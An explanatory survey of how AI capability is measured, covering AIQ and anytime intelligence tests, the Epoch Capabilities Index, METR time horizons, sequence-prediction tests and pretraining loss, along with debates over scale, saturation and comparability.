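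Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test starts with simple, brief tasks. The next task is more complex if the subject does well and simpler if it does badly. The time allowed grows as the test goes on, so a fast subject can get a score quickly and a slow one eventually has time to act. The tester can stop at any moment and estimate the score from the tasks so far. A longer test gives a better estimate, and early estimates can be far off because both the difficulty and the estimated score swing widely before they settle.

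The rewards have to be balanced for this to work. If most rewards were positive, a subject could move up to harder tasks without learning anything. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore use environments in which random behaviour earns zero on average, an idea later used in AIQ. They also require environments to respond immediately and to distinguish good agents from bad ones, since tasks in which the subject's actions make no difference would waste time in a short test.

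Adapting the difficulty also deals with the objection that simple environments dominate the universal intelligence score. The anytime test gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does, and a capable subject spends most of the test on them.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe offer versions of their tests that take speed into account and versions that ignore it. The choice matters when scores are tracked over a long period. Insa Cabrera argues against using physical time, because two machines running the same brute-force search would get different scores if one had faster hardware. Counting interactions instead avoids this problem but misses any real gain in how quickly a system thinks.

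### People and Q-learning on the same tasks

Insa Cabrera's thesis, supervised by Hernández-Orallo, tested a prototype of these ideas. The subject moves between a few connected cells, which it shares with two characters called Good and Evil. Both follow the same repeating pattern of moves. Good leaves positive rewards of up to 1, Evil leaves negative rewards down to −1, and each reward disappears after one turn. To score well, the subject must predict where Good will go next and be there when it arrives.

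The first tests ran Q-learning alone. In one eight-cell environment, it averaged about 0.625 after 10,000 moves. An agent that followed Good whenever it was within reach got about 0.5, and one that could see the characters' next moves got about 0.83. Across 300 random environments, Q-learning scored lower as the environments became more complex, as it should in a sensible test. It also scored lower when other agents shared the space, because their positions enlarged its table of situations even though the task was hardly any harder.

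For the main experiment, Insa Cabrera recruited 20 doctoral students, researchers and professors from a university department. Each person did seven tasks, which ranged in size from three to nine cells. Together the tasks took 350 moves and were designed to last about 20 minutes. Q-learning did exactly the same tasks. The people saw coloured cells and neutral symbols on a screen and knew only that they should collect positive rewards. The prototype was not adaptive, so everyone did the same sequence of sizes.

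| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference in means was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.506). A sample of 20 people is small, but the reported statistics imply a 95% interval from an advantage of about 0.05 for the people to one of about 0.09 for the program. This rules out a large human advantage on these tasks.

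Some details of the setup favoured Q-learning. Insa Cabrera had chosen its settings from 400 combinations, each tried in 1,000 sessions. Most of the people said they didn't understand how the tasks worked until halfway through, and several found the cell colours distracting. But the people were probably better than average at this kind of puzzle, and they could carry what they learned from one task to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

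Insa Cabrera concluded that the prototype could test people and programs separately but could not place them on a common scale. The thesis therefore does not rank Q-learning as equal in intelligence to a professor. Insa Cabrera attributed the problem mainly to the choice of environments. When simple programs are the most likely, the test will almost never generate an environment that rewards cooperating or applying earlier lessons, and people are good at both. Legg and Veness also suspected the environments, which they thought had simple random patterns that suit algorithms. They added that these environments did not come from a universal computer, so the experiment did not closely approximate universal intelligence.

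If Bayesian Investor had used this result to mark the human level, machines would have reached it with Q-learning in 1989.

### Newer learning programs

Most later work on AIQ has come from Vadinský and students in Prague. In *Assessing Policy Optimization agents using Algorithmic IQ test* (2023), Zeman updated the software and added Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), two deep reinforcement learning methods that use neural networks to choose actions. Zeman had to rework both methods because AIQ runs its environments the opposite way round from modern standard software.

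*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) found that, with enough training, VPG and PPO reached about the same maximum AIQ as classical Q-learning. The methods differed early in training, when Q-learning started from a higher score and PPO learned faster than VPG. The agreement between these results and earlier research on the same methods suggests that AIQ reflects learning speed fairly.

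Deep Q-learning replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, so it can handle far more situations. Dvořák, in *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ* (2024), tested two versions, using an evolutionary search to find good settings. Both ranked near the top of the agents tested so far, but neither was significantly better than plain Q-learning, probably because the network has little advantage in the test's worlds, which have only a few situations.

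*Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ* (Štipl, 2026) examines the difficulty of the environments in the algorithmic IQ (AIQ) test, using 14 agents and 5,715 programs. It measures an environment's difficulty by the effort needed to find a good strategy for it, rather than by the length of its program. Environments easier than the median accounted for 70% of the AIQ score. An alternative score, d-AIQ, gives equal weight to each of the 13 difficulty levels found.

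The new score differed significantly from the old one, but it separated agents better with only one of the two reference machines Štipl tried. The difficulty measure correlated only weakly with how well agents did (−0.23). Reweighting can't do much if the sample contains few environments that only a strong agent can master.

### Sequence tests for language models

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an AIQ or anytime-test score for a frontier language model. The closest tests use the same mathematics, but the model's task is to continue a sequence.

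In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) revives the C-test from 1998. The original test used letter series and excluded any with two reasonable answers. For example, *a, b, b, c, c* could continue with *c*, if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, or *d*, if every letter after the first appears twice. The new version uses a small language model as the reference machine and English descriptions as programs. A sequence can therefore draw on general knowledge, as in "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which lists countries clockwise around the Mediterranean.

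The difficulty of an item comes from the cheapest hint that enables the small model to continue the sequence:

difficulty = bits needed to specify the hint + log₂(number of tokens the model processes)

The less probable the hint is under the small model, given the sequence, the more bits it adds. A one-in-a-million hint adds about 20 bits. If the model then uses 1,024 tokens, that adds 10 more, for a total of 30. Each extra bit doubles the effort of a systematic search for the answer, so a score 10 bits higher means handling problems that would take about a thousand times longer to search. On many other scales, the distance between two scores has no such meaning.

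The small model can certify questions that far stronger models fail, because the test generator writes the rule first and then shows the models being tested only the sequence. Of 151 candidate items, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 to twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Harder items had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.79). For the ten models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.76. The test also has room for better models, since GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate falls below a third at 190 bits and the hardest item is at 380, though few items lie in between.

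The scores still depend on the reference machine. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, the point at which success falls to a third rose from 94 bits for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 123 for its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. With Phi-4, another small model, it fell from 125 to 115. The two machines certified different sets of items, 51 and 38 respectively, so some of the difference may be chance. But the choice between them would determine whether a series showed progress or decline between these generations.

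*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), a rival test, gives less encouraging results. Language models had to predict sequences and write formulas or programs that produce them. As the sequences became more complex, models often repeated the sequence instead of giving a rule for it. New versions of a model often did worse than old ones. However, the models discussed include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the current frontier. Hernández-Orallo also objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and doesn't rule out alternative answers, so a model can lose marks for a reasonable continuation.

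Neither test requires the model to explore. Legg and Veness criticized the original C-test for the same reason. A subject who sees a sequence already has all the evidence, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to decide what to try next and may be penalized for a bad choice.

### The price of a score

AIQ works well for a developer who changes one part of a learning program and wants to know whether the change helped. The developer can run both versions in the same environments and compare their learning curves to see whether the change improved early scores, final scores or both. The programs start without any knowledge and take little compute to run, so the developer can repeat the test as often as necessary.

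Frontier language models are much more expensive to test this way. Ten thousand programs with 100,000 cycles each require a billion actions. At one action per second, a single score would take more than 30 years, and even with 1,000 cycles per program it would take about four months. Running many copies at once would take less time but cost just as much. An adaptive test would need far fewer actions, but the only one tried on people was a simplified prototype without the adaptive part.

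It's also unclear what a developer would learn for the money. Language models already have vast knowledge, and their users want them to write software or answer medical questions. AIQ deliberately uses environments where that knowledge doesn't help. A high score would show that a model can learn from rewards in a small, unfamiliar environment, but a low score might not mean much, because thirty years of progress in reinforcement learning barely shows in scores on AIQ's longest episodes. Meanwhile, developers were already publishing benchmark results with almost every new model, so researchers could combine many existing scores without running any new tests.

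## Placing successive models on one scale

Averaging the published benchmark results would be misleading, because old and new models rarely take the same tests. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, separated the models of 2023 well. In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Falcon-7B scored 7% on it and GPT-4 scored 92%. GPT-5 would get almost every question right, so testing it on GSM8K would reveal very little. FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, is too difficult to separate early models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was much more capable. When a comparison spans several years, there may be no test that is informative for both the oldest and the newest models.

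### Linking tests through shared models

Some models take both an older test and a newer one, and their results show how much harder the newer one is. Epoch AI uses these overlaps to combine 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table shows some of its earlier data for three maths benchmarks, along with each model's ECI at the time. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of competition problems for strong school students. A dash means the data include no score.

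| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | – | – | 98 |
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | – | 117 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 7% | 1% | 130 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | – | 77% | 11% | 140 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | – | 87% | 25% | 150 |

Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 have no test in common here. But GPT-4o mini beat Llama 2-70B on GSM8K, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4o mini by 80 points on OTIS Mock AIME, so GPT-5 belongs above both. GPT-4o mini also links the two tests, since it scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME.

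GPT-4o mini links the two tests only weakly because it scored near the top of one and the bottom of the other, and at either extreme a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability. A model that scored around 50% on both would give a much better estimate of how much they differ in difficulty, but such a model may not exist when the tests are this far apart. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty can fill the gap. Epoch AI added older benchmarks to its collection and found that a wider range of difficulties made the index more precise.

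### The ECI formula

Ranking the models takes only comparisons like these. To put distances between them, Ho and colleagues needed a rule that connects ability to test scores. They supposed that a model scores close to 0% if a benchmark is much too hard for it and close to 100% if it is much too easy, with a roughly straight rise in between. A smooth S-shaped curve has this form:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

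*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%.

Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15. For a model with a capability of 130, the quantity inside σ is 0.15 × (130 − 140), or −1.5, and the predicted score is 18%. For a model at 150, the quantity is +1.5 and the predicted score is 82%. A model at 170 has a predicted score of 99%.

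The slope is shallower when the questions vary more in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. With a slope of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the models at 130 and 150 would score 38% and 62%. The shallower benchmark is useful over a wider range of capability but separates these two models less clearly.

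The formula also shows that as a benchmark saturates, its scores become much less informative about capability, even though they look more precise. Suppose the benchmark with a slope of 0.15 has 100 questions. For the model at 150, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points, which corresponds to 1.7 points of capability. For the model at 170, the standard error is only about one percentage point, but the curve is so flat there that this corresponds to 6.4 points of capability.

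### Fitting the curves and fixing the scale

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all together. Their data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because these would have too few links to the rest.

The calculation starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The calculation doesn't use the models' release dates or the computing power used to train them, so any upward trend in the results comes from the scores.

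The benchmark scores alone don't determine a unique set of capabilities and difficulties. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between them enters the formula. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also changes nothing. Researchers therefore have to choose a starting point and a unit, just as Celsius needed two fixed temperatures. In the paper, Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These models scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points.

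Only the differences between ECI scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI also refits all the scores when new results arrive, which can slightly change an old model's score even if nobody has retested it. A chart of progress should therefore take all its scores from the same fit, rather than from announcements made at different times.

Small differences in ECI may be meaningless. In the data behind the table, GPT-5 had an ECI of 149.6 at high effort and 150.0 at medium effort, even though it did better at high effort on both maths benchmarks, with 91% against 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% against 25% on FrontierMath. Scores are also less informative for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so nearly all the data comes from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how difficult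 these benchmarks are.

Epoch AI has since changed the calculation to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new version, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

No fitting method can correct bad scores. Developers may publish only their most flattering results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which publish poor results too. It is harder to correct for developers tuning their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

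### Measuring difficulty in human working time

ECI points have no meaning outside the index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised a scale that uses a more familiar unit, time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person with the right expertise. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

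The first step is baselining, in which people attempt the tasks and METR records their times. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts. AI models then attempt the same tasks, most of which involve software. Success rates fall as the human time rises, from almost 100% on the shortest tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The formula has the same form as the ECI curve, with log *h* as capability and log *t* as difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores. The slope also varies by model here, rather than by test as in the ECI.

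Suppose a model's 50% horizon is four hours and each doubling of task length lowers the quantity inside σ by 0.7. The model's chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task, 33% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore about one hour, and its 99% horizon is only about two and a half minutes. A second model, for which each doubling lowers the quantity by 1.4, could have the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of about two hours. A user who needs reliable work would prefer the second model, although the two would look equal on the usual chart.

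A model's time horizon is easy to misread because it is measured in the time a person would need for a task. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the method, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model may finish a task of that length much faster than a person, and it may also fail some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

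The human times are less certain than they appear in the charts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when only a few people attempted it. For tasks that nobody finished, METR uses an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. METR also ignores failed attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who give up on a task would have needed longer than those who finish it.

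The choice of people matters even more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a five-hour horizon could be anything from about two hours to more than eleven. The doubling time barely changed in any of these variations, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that would affect the growth rate.

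METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This version also predicted held-back results better than METR's method.

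Fitting one slope to both short and long tasks can also lower a model's horizon when its record improves. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) describes how changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its horizon by about 25%. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

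Despite these faults, the horizons agree quite well with the index. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to find a formula that converts capability into time horizon, then tested it on the rest. The match was close (*R*² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect), and the formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median *R*² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data for the same test. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but that may be luck because it covered only about ten models.

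### METR's November 2026 update

Like benchmarks, time horizons can saturate, and by early 2026 they nearly had. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. METR had just enlarged its task suite, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 models METR had previously measured.

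The larger suite was soon too easy as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and by Cotra's count the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, four of them reliably. Testers need plenty of tasks on both sides of the point where a model's success rate falls to 50% to locate it, and the suite had very few beyond it.

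Adding longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. One attempt at a 40-hour task occupies an expert for a full working week, and three attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. The lengths of the longest tasks are therefore more often estimated than measured, so the horizons of the best models depend on the least reliable human times. An index like the ECI avoids this problem because it doesn't use human completion times.

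METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is more than three times the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6, although the change of tasks makes the ratio uncertain.

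METR also tested work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

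These results limit what a one-week horizon implies. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and maths because software can check the answers. Training a model to choose a promising research direction is much harder, since nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Either kind of work might take a person a week, but a horizon based mostly on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how well a model does the other kind.

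The update also includes METR's own capability index, the MCI, and an appendix on the index's statistical method. METR so far publishes two measures of general progress, one in hours and one on an abstract scale.

### One dimension or several

All these measures give each model a single number. The ECI therefore implies that a more capable model should do better on every benchmark, apart from chance. The data contain clear exceptions. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Falcon-180B both have an ECI of about 114, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 84% on GSM8K and Falcon-180B scored 54%.

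Some of the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google on images. Epoch AI later found a second component in benchmark scores, besides general capability, and named it "Claudiness".

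A general score can still be useful if there is a second dimension, provided it is small. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested how much a second dimension adds. They ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and every model took every task, unlike in the ECI data. They then gave a new model a few questions and tried to predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted.

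Their best method gives each model a general ability, which affects every question, and several further abilities that affect some questions more than others. It chooses each question according to the answers so far, as in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's adaptive test. Its predictions were off by less than seven percentage points on average after 16 questions, and by less than six after 128. It beat methods that used a single ability. Such accuracy from so few questions suggests that most abilities are correlated. However, the main results leave out reasoning models, which now make up the frontier.

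A single number is more obviously inadequate when people take the tests too. Most people solve the ARC puzzles almost perfectly but score at about chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Many AI models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC. If one number determined the scores, the group with the higher number would do better on both tests.

A four-skill version of the index from August 2026 separates puzzle solving, scientific knowledge, work on long tasks and performance on older question-and-answer tests. It includes nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts, as if they were additional models. The best AI models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge. On long tasks, they had just reached the level of a skilled generalist. On puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below experts. This comparison predates GPT-6 Astra,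 which did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI-3.

Four dimensions predict held-back scores much better than one, but the data are barely enough to estimate them. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and repeated runs of the calculation at first settled on different sets of skills. To get a consistent answer, the analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family has probably improved on the last. The second assumption builds some progress into the scores, which is a problem when they are used to measure progress. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below the average person on puzzles.

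Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 would have maths results typical of a model whose general index is 160.

If ability has more than one dimension, the mix of benchmarks affects the trend. Suppose the next generation gains 20 points in coding and none in understanding images. The general score would rise by about 10 points if the two skills counted equally, and by 15 if coding made up three quarters of the mix. Adding several hard coding benchmarks could therefore make progress look faster even if the models were the same.

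### Does one point always mean the same amount?

The ECI of the best models has risen in a fairly straight line, while their time horizons have curved sharply upwards. Both trends describe much the same models, and the two measures are closely related. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, successive models scoring 130, 135, 140, 145 and 150 would have time horizons in the ratio 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The same progress can therefore look steady or explosive, depending on which measure is plotted.

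Lewis argues that neither axis is right. As with universal intelligence, equal steps on the scale are not guaranteed to represent equal increases in capability, whereas each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. In Lewis's view, we can usually tell from current measurements which model is better, but not by how much.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index, but holds that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress.

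Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the formula, not the data. In the worked example, going from 18% to 50% and going from 50% to 82% each count as ten points because the chosen S-shaped curve spaces the scores that way. Other curves fit benchmark results about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis concedes that this makes little difference to the overall picture. If we replace each model's ECI with its rank, the ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with the original scores.

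The more serious difficulty is that benchmarks and models develop together. People design new benchmarks to separate current models, and the new tests may cover a wider or narrower range of ability than the old ones. If AI progress slowed just as new tests began to cover narrower ranges, each small gain in ability would produce a large gain in scores, and the index might keep rising as before. The formula can separate the two effects only if every benchmark's curve has exactly the same shape apart from its position and slope. Lewis considers that doubtful, and real benchmarks fit the curve to varying degrees.

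School testing has a version of this problem. Testers link exams for different ages to follow children's progress over many years, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks. Depending on the method, older children can appear to be pulling away from younger ones or levelling off, and there is little evidence to show which is right. School testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of children to work with, whereas Lewis puts the ECI's data at about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with most models taking only a minority of the tests.

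Equal slopes would solve part of the problem. Ten extra points of capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by 4.5 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, but by only 1.6 on one with a slope of 0.05. With equal slopes, ten points would multiply the odds by the same amount on every benchmark, just as a given lead in chess ratings implies the same odds of winning at any level. But the scale would measure only how well a model answers test questions, and a model with twice the odds of answering a maths question correctly isn't necessarily twice as good at maths.

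Time horizons at least have a real unit and a real zero, but Lewis objects that treating their length as a direct measure of capability leads to absurd results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so a single version update, with its gain of 426 minutes, would count as a bigger advance than the whole earlier history of AI. Measured in doublings, the same update is a gain of only 1.3, whereas going from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5 takes more than eight.

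Lewis suspects that the exponential curve reflects how long people take on tasks more than how AI improves. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. A mathematician might finish in an hour a problem that would take a novice weeks of study, without being hundreds of times better at maths in any ordinary sense. A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks taken from METR's code. If human time does grow exponentially with relative difficulty, steady growth in AI ability could produce exponential growth in horizons. Consistent with this, a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it completes.

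The best reply is to make a narrower claim, such as "the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time has doubled." This claim is about hours of human work, so it can be true whatever the correct scale of capability is, or even if there isn't one. For many purposes, people want to know about hours. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and Lewis allows that doing tasks twice as long could reasonably count as being twice as productive. The narrower claim still depends on which tasks METR chose and how quickly its contractors worked, but better data can reduce these ordinary measurement problems.

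Finding a sudden change of pace doesn't require knowing the true scale. Changing the scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sharp corner at one date. If a trend suddenly becomes steeper, the corner should appear on any smoothly related scale.

But joining tests into one scale may itself change the slope of the trend where two tests meet. METR's original suite combined very short tasks with longer ones from another collection, and Lewis thinks a model's score may rise faster once it has mastered the first set. The ECI also gained many reasoning benchmarks around the time reasoning models appeared. Lewis therefore suspects that the joins could partly explain the apparent acceleration in both series in 2024. A single unchanged benchmark would have no joins, but it would saturate before covering enough generations of models to show a trend.

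## Prediction loss as a measure of progress and as a proposed limit

Pretraining loss comes closer than any benchmark to a single unchanging test that can follow many generations of models. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL) and other methods to turn the resulting base model into an assistant that can solve problems and use tools. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it hasn't seen, so it doesn't measure the effects of later training.

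### From probabilities to a score

To calculate the loss, a tester takes a passage and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and the loss for the passage is the average over its tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and two models start from "I" and give the other three words these probabilities:

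| Token | Older model's probability | Loss | Newer model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 | 5% | 3.00 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 | 4% | 3.22 |
| Average | | 2.61 | | 2.30 |

Researchers call this average the cross-entropy loss or the log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average, so it is 13.6 for the older model and 10.0 for the newer one. The newer model is roughly as uncertain as if it had to pick from 10 equally likely tokens each time.

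A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones, and the receiver can run the model to decode them. The ideal code for a token with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long, so doubling the probability saves one bit. On a sample of OpenAI's code, the base model behind o3 had a loss of 0.902, or 1.30 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, or 1.10 bits. If both models split the sample into the same tokens, Astra could compress it into a file about 16% smaller.

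To compress text well, a model has to find the patterns in it, and some of those patterns depend on facts or reasoning. For example, a model that can follow a proof will be better at predicting its next line. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training a compressor on a very large body of text, and that the other methods mostly put that intelligence to use.

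Loss doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does, because almost any long text contains some tokens that are easy to predict, some that take expert knowledge and some that no existing model predicts well. Loss also improves when a model raises the probability of the right token from 2% to 4%, even though the model would still guess wrong. Loss can't fall to zero, because even a perfect model could not predict a randomly chosen password.

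### OpenAI's series

OpenAI published loss figures on 22 November 2026 for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the debate that followed, lists losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

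Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Because GPT-5.2 was far more capable, Mowshowitz concludes that, with the exception of the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the base model was finished.

Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this change. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token is higher even though the model is no worse.

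The choice of text may matter too. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so they could improve on OpenAI's sample without improving as much elsewhere. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced the same problem when they trained small models on public data collections from different years. They decided that loss on a fixed text could not fairly compare models with different training data, so they used ten sets of benchmark questions instead. They found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If data matter this much for frontier models too, a model's loss could depend heavily on how closely its training text resembles the test text.

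In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight base models on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, using only text written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results correlated strongly, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's trend is peculiar to code. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small.

### Loss as a shared measure

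Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by loss and to base shared safety standards on it. Publishing the loss figures showed competitors where OpenAI stood, but Pachocki thought the need for common standards was more urgent. In 机器之心's summary of the case, loss reflects a wide range of abilities in one number, is slow to saturate and can signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

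Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that because better methods now get much more out of each calculation. Measuring loss captures these improvements, which a compute threshold misses.

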